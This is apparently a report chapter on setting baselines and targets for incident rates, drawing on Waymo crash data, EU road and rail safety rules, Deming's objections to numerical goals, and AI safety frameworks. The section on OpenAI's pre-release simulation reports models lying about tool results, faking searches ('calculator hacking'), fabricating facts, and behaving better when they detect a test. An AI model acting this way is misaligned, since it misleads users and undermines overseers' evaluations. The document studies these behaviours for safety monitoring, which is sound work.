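Companies that operate self-driving cars report minor crashes that human drivers often don't. An order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, required companies to report even trivial contact until a 2025 amendment raised the threshold. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that 60% of all crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both sets of records capture more reliably. Regardless of fault, it counts crashes in which anyone is reported injured, crashes in which an airbag deploys, and crashes in which the police report marks someone as killed or incapacitated.

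The baseline should also use the same unit as the rate compared with it. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When a Waymo car hits another car, Waymo's record includes only its own car and that car's miles, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that is as safe as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

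A comparison between an incident rate and a baseline is hard to interpret when the two are measured differently. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles and compares this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The comparison needs caution, as the paper notes, because the incident count includes near misses and software anomalies from several jurisdictions, while the mileage covers only California. A human benchmark can also be too high. Cruise, a former robotaxi operator, used a rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million, for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the assumptions behind that figure for making human drivers look worse than they are. Teoh and colleagues found a human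 rate of 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area.

#### Matching by place and road

Waymo's human benchmark starts from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways, for which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, have since worked out separate benchmarks. The company then weights each part of a city by its own share of driving there:

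$$r_H = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in that area. For example, if people crash 6 times per million miles in a city's centre and 2 times in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average rate is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the weighted benchmark is 5. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found that this weighting raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix.

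Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks by hour and day.

#### Expected and observed crashes

Multiplying the benchmark by Waymo's miles gives the number of crashes to expect from average human drivers. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes:

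| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate | Expected crashes | Observed crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Waymo corrects only the injury benchmark for unreported human crashes. If police hear of 68 in every 100 injury crashes, the correction multiplies the human rate by about 1.47. Without it, Waymo's injury-crash rate would be 74% below the human benchmark. Leaving the serious-injury benchmark uncorrected probably favours human drivers slightly.

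The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on three crashes, where 58 were expected. The exact Poisson interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Each additional crash would lower the reduction by 1.7 percentage points, so the change from 94% in the previous update carries almost no information. When Waymo can't obtain a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of this category. If two of these crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 91%.

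For the percentage differences, Waymo uses an interval that also allows for chance in the human count. Suppose the company has $k$ crashes in $E_W$ miles and human drivers have $m$ crashes in $E_H$ miles. Each of the $k + m$ crashes then belongs to Waymo with probability

$$q = \frac{r_W E_W}{r_W E_W + r_H E_H}$$

An exact binomial interval for $q$ can be converted into an interval for the ratio $r_W/r_H$. Because people drive billions of miles in these cities, nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's own count. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval hardly changes once human mileage exceeds 100 million.

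The reduction is uneven across crash types. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, 404 injury crashes were expected but only 15 were observed. Front-to-rear crashes fall much less, from 169 expected to 88 observed, and are nearly half of Waymo's total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data but can't measure a rate. Its results for intersections point in the same direction as Waymo's.

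#### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, read the written accounts of 736 crashes that companies reported from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for about 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over some 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

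The 81% is close to Waymo's own 82%, but the two figures use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, or 5.3 times as high. The correction for unreported crashes and the largest weighting effect that Chen and colleagues found would together explain a factor of about 2.2. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues used records for the whole urban area around San Francisco.

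If Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is compared with the lower benchmark, the reduction falls from 90% to 47%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police, but it does show that the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. In the same study, the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes, its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

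#### Objections and replies

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's lower accident rate may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the gap, though Waymo helped conduct the study.

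Whether a human baseline should include distracted and drunk drivers is harder to settle. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare with either how people drive or how well they could drive. The safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers a careful driver as the standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies this standard to a Waymo crash during a school drop-off in Santa Monica. The car might compare well on reaction time, but a careful driver would have slowed down before any child ran into the road.

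Waymo cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. An empty Waymo was involved in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on passengers, fell by just as much. Empty miles still matter for claims about lives and injuries, such as Waymo's September 2026 announcement that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number depends on the assumption that human drivers would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million miles, including the empty ones.

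Pooling all miles since the service began is a more serious weakness for monitoring. About 51 million of the 271 million miles date from the second quarter of 2026. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled in that quarter, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Waymo replies that splitting the data by software version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it approves each release through a separate process. This argument is reasonable for rare outcomes such as serious injuries, but less so for injury crashes, since 183 is enough to calculate at least a yearly figure. The human benchmark shows that the service as a whole does better than average human drivers, but checking whether the latest software is worse than earlier versions requires one of the other baselines.

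Outsiders can repeat Waymo's calculations because it publishes its mileage. Other companies don't have to, and in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says current data collection isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. A similar benchmark for a chatbot would need the rate at which friends, helplines or doctors give harmful replies to people in crisis, and the number of such conversations.

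### A forecast made before release

A new model has no past rate of its own. Its developer can forecast one, then compare the forecast with what happens after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this by replaying old conversations with the new model. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
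2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for every category and count the flagged replies. Their share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The sample reflects ordinary use, unlike test prompts that developers choose for their difficulty. The model is also less likely to label it as a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of conventional tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with users, which would make the forecast too low.

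Williams and colleagues tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were retrospective for every model except GPT-5.4. They registered their predictions for that model on 6 March 2026 and revised them on 20 April, after its release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

#### Forecasting the direction of change

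In the headline result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts were right in 7. The cases came from three releases and all involved disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Across all 20 categories, including deceptive behaviour, the simulation's accuracy for changes of that size was 84%.

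These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by that much. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of the 27 disallowed-content cases (74%), while the difficult prompts were right in 16 of them.

#### Forecasting the rate

Forecasting an actual rate is harder. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but using the old rates as forecasts would also give a high correlation, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others.

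A better test is whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change. For each category, Williams and colleagues scored a forecast rate $p$ against the $K$ flagged replies among $N$ real ones:

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis looked more favourable to the simulation, partly because someone entered the previous rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

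The simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a behaviour is stable, the old rate is hard to improve on because it comes from real use and has no simulation error.

Four categories for GPT-5.4 show how the verdict on one release can depend on the baseline. Rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous version | Forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ previous | Actual ÷ forecast |
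|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 21 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The method worked best for lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. In its revised forecast, made after release but before it saw the real counts, the team predicted a threefold rise and was almost exactly right. A team that compared the rate only with the forecast would have found nothing wrong, although the behaviour had tripled. By contrast, claims of first-hand experience, such as having visited a place, became 30% less common but were still more than twice as frequent as forecast.

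The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled. To find the cause, the team simulated GPT-5.4 again with conversations from its own period of use. Most of the large errors remained, so a change in what users asked could not explain them. The main cause was that the simulated setting differed from the real product, for instance in how its tools worked. With a perfect copy of the setting, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

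A developer can look for this kind of error before release by simulating the current model on its own conversations. If the simulated rate for a behaviour is far below the rate already measured in use, the forecast for the next model deserves little trust. Reproducing the setting is hardest for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the team used another model to imitate the tools' responses. After the team gave that model access to the original code and records of past tool use, a checker could no longer do much better than guessing when telling simulated work from real work.

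Outside researchers can use the method with public conversations, but less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Neither source is useful for estimating the rates of the rarest harms. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

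## Setting a target level and a path towards it

A baseline shows whether a rate has risen or fallen, but someone has to decide how low it should be. AI developers have few precedents of their own for this. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, call for work on acceptable baselines for continuing harms such as non-consensual deepfakes, and on how large a change should trigger escalation. Safety managers in older fields mostly set a level in one of four ways: they divide a tolerable total of harm by expected use, match or beat a comparator, cut the last period's rate by a fixed percentage, or extend a past trend.

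### Harm budgets

A harm budget is the total number of incidents that a developer or regulator will tolerate in a period. Dividing the budget $B$ by the expected exposure $E_t$ in year $t$ gives the target level for that year:

$$T_t = \frac{B}{E_t}$$

Suppose a chatbot's developer sets a budget of 120 serious incidents a year and expects 2 billion conversations. The target level is then 6 incidents per 100 million conversations. If use grows to 6 billion conversations a year within two years and the budget stays at 120, the target has to fall to 2. For the dates in between, the developer can use a constant-percentage path, which lowers the target by the same proportion each year. Over $n$ years the path is

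$$T_t = T_0\left(\frac{T_n}{T_0}\right)^{t/n}$$

In the example, the path falls by 42% a year and reaches about 3.5 at the midpoint. The table compares this path with a promise to improve by 5% a year, assuming that use also grows by a steady percentage.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 2 billion | 3.5 billion | 6 billion |
| Budget path, per 100 million | 6 | 3.5 | 2 |
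| Incidents allowed | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 5% yearly cut, per 100 million | 6 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Incidents allowed | 120 | 197 | 325 |

Under the 5% promise, the developer could meet its target every year while the number of serious incidents nearly tripled. A 5% cut keeps the total from rising only if use grows by no more than about 5% a year, and some AI products have grown far faster. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, so incidents per user would have had to fall by 65% to keep the total unchanged.

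The path depends on the accuracy of the growth forecast. If use reached 6 billion conversations after one year instead of two, a target of 3.5 would allow about 210 incidents. The developer can avoid this by committing to the budget and recalculating the target each quarter from measured use.

A target also needs some margin for chance. If the true rate is exactly 6 per 100 million, the yearly count will exceed the budget of 120 nearly half the time. Under the Poisson model, the true rate would have to be about 5.2 per 100 million for the count to stay within the budget in 95% of years.

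Whoever sets the budget has to choose the figure of 120, since the arithmetic doesn't determine it. The easiest choice is the current year's count, but choosing it means assuming without argument that today's harm is acceptable. They also have to decide whether the budget should stay fixed as use grows, since the system's benefits may grow too. A fixed budget makes least sense when the system replaces something more dangerous. At the rates Waymo publishes, moving a million miles from human drivers to its cars adds 0.67 injury crashes and removes 3.77, so a cap on Waymo's own crashes would eventually block an expansion that lowers the total. A fixed budget makes more sense where the system creates new exposure, such as conversations people would not otherwise have had.

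### Parity with a comparator

For a system that takes over an existing task, the target can be a multiple of the rate for the people or machines it replaces:

$$T = f\, r_C$$

Here $r_C$ is the comparator's rate. Setting $f = 1$ requires parity, and $f = 0.5$ requires half as many incidents.

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show that their vehicles will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. An overall comparison alone could hide a shift in risk from one type of crash to another. Suppose human drivers have 3.6 crashes with other vehicles and 0.4 with pedestrians per million miles, while an automated car has 1.8 and 0.8. The car's total is 35% lower, but it hits pedestrians twice as often, so it would pass the overall test and fail the one for pedestrians.

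A footnote to the regulation gives an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, for bringing such vehicles to market. The figure comes from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical rules for automated valet parking but did not change the footnote.

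Because the criterion is set per hour, the number of deaths it allows per mile depends on speed. It allows 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles at an average of 20 miles per hour and 0.17 at 60 miles per hour, so a slow city taxi is allowed three times as many deaths per mile as a lorry on a motorway.

In its guidance on applying the regulation, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, acknowledges that the $10^{-7}$ figure reflects the average accident record, not the performance of competent and careful drivers. Manufacturers have to take those drivers' performance into account where data exist. They may also allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and the guidance suggests raising the acceptance criteria over time.

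Setting the target at parity with existing performance carries over any faults in that performance. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026), around 19,500 people died on EU roads in 2025. If every vehicle were automated and exactly as safe as today's traffic, about as many would die each year.

An old or badly matched comparator can make the target even looser. In its comments on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council objected that criteria for valet parking could be set using decades-old national data on several types of vehicle. It wanted recent data for the same area and service. France's transport directorate, DGITM (2022), worked out separate reference accident rates for different types of service, so the maker of an automated bus can compare it with buses.

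### Percentage cuts

When no suitable comparator exists, as with most chatbot harms, the system's own record is the obvious alternative. A common rule in aviation takes the mean rate of the previous period, $\bar r_k$, and sets the next target a fixed proportion $c$ below it:

$$T_{k+1} = (1 - c)\,\bar r_k$$

Setting each year's target as a percentage cut from the previous year's rate is simple, but it loosens the target after a bad year. Suppose last year's rate was 6 and the developer promises a 5% cut, to 5.7. If the rate instead rises to 7.2, another 5% cut gives a target of 6.84, which is looser than the one the developer just missed. A path set from one fixed baseline avoids this problem.

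ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), from the UN agency for civil aviation, defines a safety performance target as the intended value of an indicator over a given period. In its worked example, an organisation had 100 runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, per million movements in 2018 and wants to halve that rate by 2022. Its targets are fewer than 78 in 2019 and fewer than 64 in 2020, whereas cutting the rate by the same percentage each year would require 84 and 71. The organisation's targets are much steeper at first and would complete 72% of the reduction in half the time. That makes sense if the easiest fixes come first, and it leaves two years to recover from a setback. The organisation needs that time because it meets the 2019 target but misses the 2020 one. ICAO keeps targets separate from alert levels, the values that start an investigation.

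#### Road deaths in the EU and the United States

The EU has pledged to halve its road deaths by 2030. The target is a total, so any growth in traffic makes it harder to reach. Counting from 2019, the European Transport Safety Council calculates that deaths needed to fall by 6.1% a year:

$$1 - 0.5^{1/11} = 0.061$$

By 2025 this path required a 31% reduction, and the EU had achieved 15%. Making up the difference would take cuts of about 10% a year until 2030. Deaths fell by 2% in 2025, or by 3% according to the figures in FERSI's *New Publication from ERSO* (2026).

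Agence Europe's *Road fatalities decreasing at a rate insufficient to achieve 2030 targets* cites a lower requirement from the European Commission, 4.6% a year. The Commission probably assumes a straight line, because halving deaths over 11 years means cutting them by about 4.5% of the 2019 total each year. A compound rate of 4.6% a year would reduce deaths by only 40% by 2030. Anyone who publishes a yearly percentage therefore needs to state whether it applies to the starting total or to the previous year's.

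US federal highway rules smooth out single years. Each state sets yearly targets for deaths and for serious injuries, both as totals and per vehicle mile, and a fifth for people killed or seriously injured while walking or cycling. All five measures are five-year rolling averages:

$$\bar x_t = \frac{x_t + x_{t-1} + x_{t-2} + x_{t-3} + x_{t-4}}{5}$$

A state counts as making significant progress if it meets its target or does better than its baseline on at least four of the five measures. Averaging over five years keeps one unlucky year from dominating the result, but four of those years are already over when the target year begins. If a state had 100 deaths in each of those four years, it would have to cut deaths to 90 in the last year to reach an average of 98. For a chatbot, a five-year average would also mix many models, so it would be of little use for judging the current one.

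### Holding the line on European railways

EU railways have the weakest form of percentage target, a reduction of zero percent. When the EU opened its rail markets to competition, legislators wanted assurance that safety would not get worse in any country. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) sets out the method.

For each country and each group of people at risk, the EU's rail agency adds up deaths and serious injuries from significant accidents, with one serious injury counting as 0.1 of a death. It divides the sum by a measure of traffic, such as train-kilometres. From several years of these rates, $x_i$, it calculates a national reference value:

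$$NRV = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\max\left(|x_i - \bar x|,\ 0.01\,\bar x\right)}$$

A year gets less weight the further its rate is from the ordinary mean $\bar x$. Rates of 2, 3, 4 and 11, for instance, have a mean of 5 but give a reference value of 4. One disaster therefore can't leave a country with a generous limit for years afterwards. If more than two of the years have no deaths or serious injuries, the agency drops the formula and chooses a value after consulting the country. Anyone setting a target for a very rare AI harm would face the same difficulty.

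The common safety target for all countries is the lower of two numbers:

$$CST = \min\left(\max_j NRV_j,\ 10 \times \text{European average}\right)$$

Each country's limit is its own reference value or the common target, whichever is lower. Only a country whose reference value is more than ten times the European average has to improve, while the rest have to avoid getting worse.

The agency checks this every year in up to four steps:

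1. The country passes if either its latest yearly rate or its weighted average for recent years is no higher than the limit.
2. Otherwise it passes if the weighted average is within 20% of the limit. The agency may first leave out one accident that was worse than any in the reference period.
3. If the country still fails, the agency checks whether this is its first such failure in three years.
4. The agency also checks whether accidents per train-kilometre have risen by more than chance would explain.

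The result is acceptable performance, possible deterioration or probable deterioration. If the result is possible or probable deterioration, the country has to explain the likely causes. For probable deterioration, the country also submits a safety plan if appropriate.

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Ex-post evaluation CSM CST* (2022) found that the lack of updates to the reference values had made the results less accurate. The common target also did nothing to bring countries closer together, because it was equal to the highest national value. Enforcement was also weak. From 2014 to 2019, the agency found deteriorations that required 31 national reports, but governments sent 17. The evaluation still judged the method worth keeping, partly because it is often a country's only source of numerical safety targets.

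The European Union Agency for Railways recommended updating the reference values automatically, but its *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025) was the fourteenth assessment to use the same set. The report covers accidents from 2019 to 2023, while the 2009 formula bases the reference values on 2004 to 2009. A country that has halved its rate since then could let it more than double before failing the second step. In 2026, the agency's page on its *Common Safety Method on Common Safety Targets* still lists outdated reference values among the known weaknesses. A fixed baseline guards against slow drift, but someone has to tighten it when performance improves.

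### Extrapolating a trend

A developer whose incident rate has been falling may simply want to extend the line. The argument for doing so has three factual premises:

1. The past decline was real.
2. Its causes will persist.
3. Use of the system will stay similar.

If all three premises hold, the rate should keep falling at about the same pace, and next year's forecast looks like a reasonable target. Each premise is weaker for AI than for roads or railways.

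A new grader or an unusually bad starting month can make the incident rate appear to fall. The developer needs to use the same definition and calibrated grader throughout, or regrade old and new samples together.

The second premise, that the rate follows a steady trend, is the hardest to defend. Road deaths can fall steadily for years as newer cars replace old ones, but a chatbot's rate may jump whenever its developer releases a model or changes a safeguard. In the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues, the share of bad replies about self-harm stayed at 60% from January to July 2025, then fell to 8% by October. Extrapolating the January to October trend at a constant percentage decline gives 4.1% three months later, while starting from July gives 1.1%. There is no reason in the data to prefer either starting month.

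An incident rate can also jump upward. If the rate of abusive replies that Williams and colleagues counted had fallen as much after GPT-5.2 as before it, GPT-5.4's rate would have been 8.3 per 100,000. The actual rate was nearly five times as high.

Use is also likely to change, because customers may give a better agent longer tasks. If a developer halves an agent's risk per action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, but the typical task grows from 50 actions to 500, the rate per task rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. A forecast based only on the model's improvement would have been 0.25%.

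Even if the forecast is right, a developer that adopts its own forecast as a target is only promising to do what it already expects to do. It is also adding a fourth premise, that the past pace was good enough. That depends on how much harm is tolerable, which can't be determined from a trend.

Extrapolation is more useful for checking whether a target chosen in another way is realistic. If EU road deaths keep falling by 2% a year, they will be about 23% below the 2019 level in 2030, less than half the promised reduction. A chatbot developer that needs a 42% cut each year but has been achieving only 10% needs new safeguards, slower growth or a different budget.

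### Separate targets by severity

The railway method combines deaths and injuries into a single number by counting ten serious injuries as one death, so a fall in injuries can offset a rise in deaths. A year with 10 deaths and 100 serious injuries scores 20, and so does a year with 15 deaths and 50 serious injuries, although deaths have risen by half. Separate targets for each severity class avoid this, but each class has fewer incidents, which makes its rate noisier.

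Different classes of incident may also need different methods. Minor failures are common enough that a developer can set the target as a percentage reduction. A budget suits serious incidents, where the main concern is the total number of people harmed. The worst outcomes are too rare to measure their rate by counting. At 2 billion conversations a year, a tolerance of one catastrophe in 100 years is one in 200 billion conversations. A developer can state that level but has to support it with tests, analysis and data on less harmful events.

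Railways also set separate values for different groups, including passengers, staff, people using level crossings and trespassers. A separate value could be worthwhile for children who use chatbots. Suppose children are 10% of users and start with the same incident rate as adults. If their rate tripled while the adult rate fell by 25%, the overall rate would still fall by 2.5%.

#### Zero as a target

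For a widely used system, a limit of zero doesn't distinguish good performance from bad, although it is the only level that avoids the argument about how much harm to tolerate. If the chatbot developer in the earlier example cut its rate from 6 to 1 per 100 million conversations, 2 billion conversations would still produce about 20 serious incidents a year. The chance of a year with none would be about 1 in 500 million. The developer would miss a target of zero every year, with or without the improvement.

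Zero can still serve as a long-term aim. In 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted the goal of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries, and in 2025 the country had 19 road deaths per million inhabitants, compared with an EU average of 43. Sweden already had some of Europe's safest roads in 1997, so the goal can't explain the whole difference. Zero is also realistic where a system's design can rule out an incident. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete its records, so a single deletion would show that the restriction had failed.

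### Deming's objection

The best-known argument against using numerical targets at all comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War. In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, he urged managers to abolish numerical goals. He argued that a stable process keeps producing its usual results whatever goal a manager announces, and that a goal for an unstable process has no basis because nobody can predict the results. In both cases, improvement requires changing the process itself, and Deming asked managers what method they would use to achieve it.

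If a chatbot averages 3 serious errors a month and its developer announces a goal of no more than 2 but changes nothing else, the average stays at 3. The team still meets the goal in 42% of months by luck. Its managers may well praise those months and demand explanations for the others, although the months differ only by chance.

A team can answer Deming's question by listing the measures it plans to use to reach the target and estimating the effect of each. If a new safety filter should prevent 30% of incidents and further training should prevent 20% of the remainder, together they would cut the rate by 44%, just enough for the first year of the budget path. Either estimate could turn out wrong, but the team would then know which measure fell short. If the planned measures added up to a cut of only 15%, the team would know in advance that the target was unrealistic.

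Deming's argument is also weaker against a target that serves as a limit. He was attacking goals that managers impose on workers who can't change the system, whereas a developer can change, restrict or withdraw its system. A maximum tolerable rate helps the developer decide whether to do so even if nobody yet knows how to reduce the rate, just as a weight limit on a bridge is useful even if nobody plans to strengthen it.

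ICAO recommends targets but shares some of these worries. It considers them unsuitable for some indicators, such as the number of safety reports, where a maximum would discourage reporting and a minimum would encourage trivial reports. For others, it prefers setting a desired trend to setting a fixed number. It also warns that people may relax once they have met a target, and that meeting one doesn't always mean safety has improved.

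Numerical targets are useful mainly because they expose failure. The 15% fall in EU road deaths over six years is about half of what the EU's target path required, but without that path it would look like steady progress. Setting a target also makes an organisation decide how much harm it will accept while it can still do so calmly. For serious harms, these advantages seem to outweigh Deming's objection, provided the target comes with a method for reaching it and somebody reviews it as use grows. They are weaker when the target is a 5% cut in a rare harm, because a change that small may be impossible to detect.

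### Numbers in AI developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they assess and limit the most serious risks of their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 2026, compares these frameworks across companies. It describes the following numbers:

| Developer | Number in the framework | Purpose |
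|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage | Defines large-scale harm |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Defines severe harm |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Defines catastrophic malicious use |
| Meta | Scores on cybersecurity tests | Helps classify a model's risk |
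| Google DeepMind | No figure for the size of severe harm | – |

Anthropic's figures closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's AI safety law, SB 53. xAI also sets numerical thresholds for test results on biological and chemical weapons and on loss of control.

The figures for deaths and damage define how bad an outcome has to be, but not how often it may happen. "More than 50 deaths" becomes a target only with a probability attached, such as less than one chance in 10,000 a year. Anthropic considers both the scale and the probability of harm when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does so using risk tiers that the Index describes as qualitative. The test thresholds are closer to a rate, but they apply to behavior in tests rather than in ordinary use.

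Regulation may push developers further. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable systemic risk, with safety margins for uncertainty. The thresholds in developers' frameworks have mostly been capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do and what safeguards it then needs. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

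No developer appears to have published a maximum rate of harm for a chatbot or agent in ordinary use, although rates to which such a limit could apply exist. If OpenAI had used the railway standard for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.2's flagged rates as the reference and a 20% tolerance, the limits per 100,000 turns would have been 6.1 for unsafe help on self-harm, 4.2 for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 15.1 for encouraging unhealthy dependence. GPT-5.4 would have stayed within the first limit, exceeded the second by about a quarter and reached more than twice the third.

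## Ordinary variation and special causes

When an incident rate rises above its baseline or target, someone has to decide whether the system has changed or the rise is due to chance. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories developed a method for making this decision in factories. He distinguished two kinds of variation by how each can be removed. Common-cause variation is the ups and downs that a stable process produces by itself, and reducing it requires changing the process. A special cause is an identifiable event or change that moves the rate beyond its ordinary variation, and the remedy is to find and address it.

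Mohammed's *Statistical Process Control* (2024) uses handwriting to illustrate the difference between ordinary variation and special causes. Seven copies of the letter "a", written with the same hand and pen, differ slightly. Studying the best one teaches nothing, because the same process produced them all. Changing the process by typing the letters would make them more uniform. Another "a" looks obviously different because Mohammed wrote it with the other hand.

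A month with 5 serious errors is ordinary for a chatbot that averages 3. To lower the average, its developer should pool the errors from many months and look for the most frequent types, instead of asking what went wrong in that one month. If a month has 30 errors, the developer should ask what changed.

### False alarms and missed changes

A developer can look for the cause of a chance fluctuation or dismiss a real change as chance, and avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes files 20 times in an average week. If its developer investigates every week with at least 29 deletions, about two standard deviations above the mean, it will investigate 3.4% of ordinary weeks, or nearly two a year. If the true rate rises by 50%, the developer has a 60% chance of investigating in any given week. Raising the threshold to 34, about three standard deviations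 above the mean, reduces false alarms to one every seven years but lowers the weekly chance of noticing the 50% rise to 26%.

The usual threshold is three standard deviations, a compromise between unnecessary investigations and missed problems. A developer might choose a lower threshold for severe harms, since an unnecessary investigation does far less harm than another month of serious incidents. It should also investigate each severe incident individually, even when the monthly count is ordinary. A slightly higher count doesn't necessarily mean the system has become worse.

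### Deming's funnel experiment

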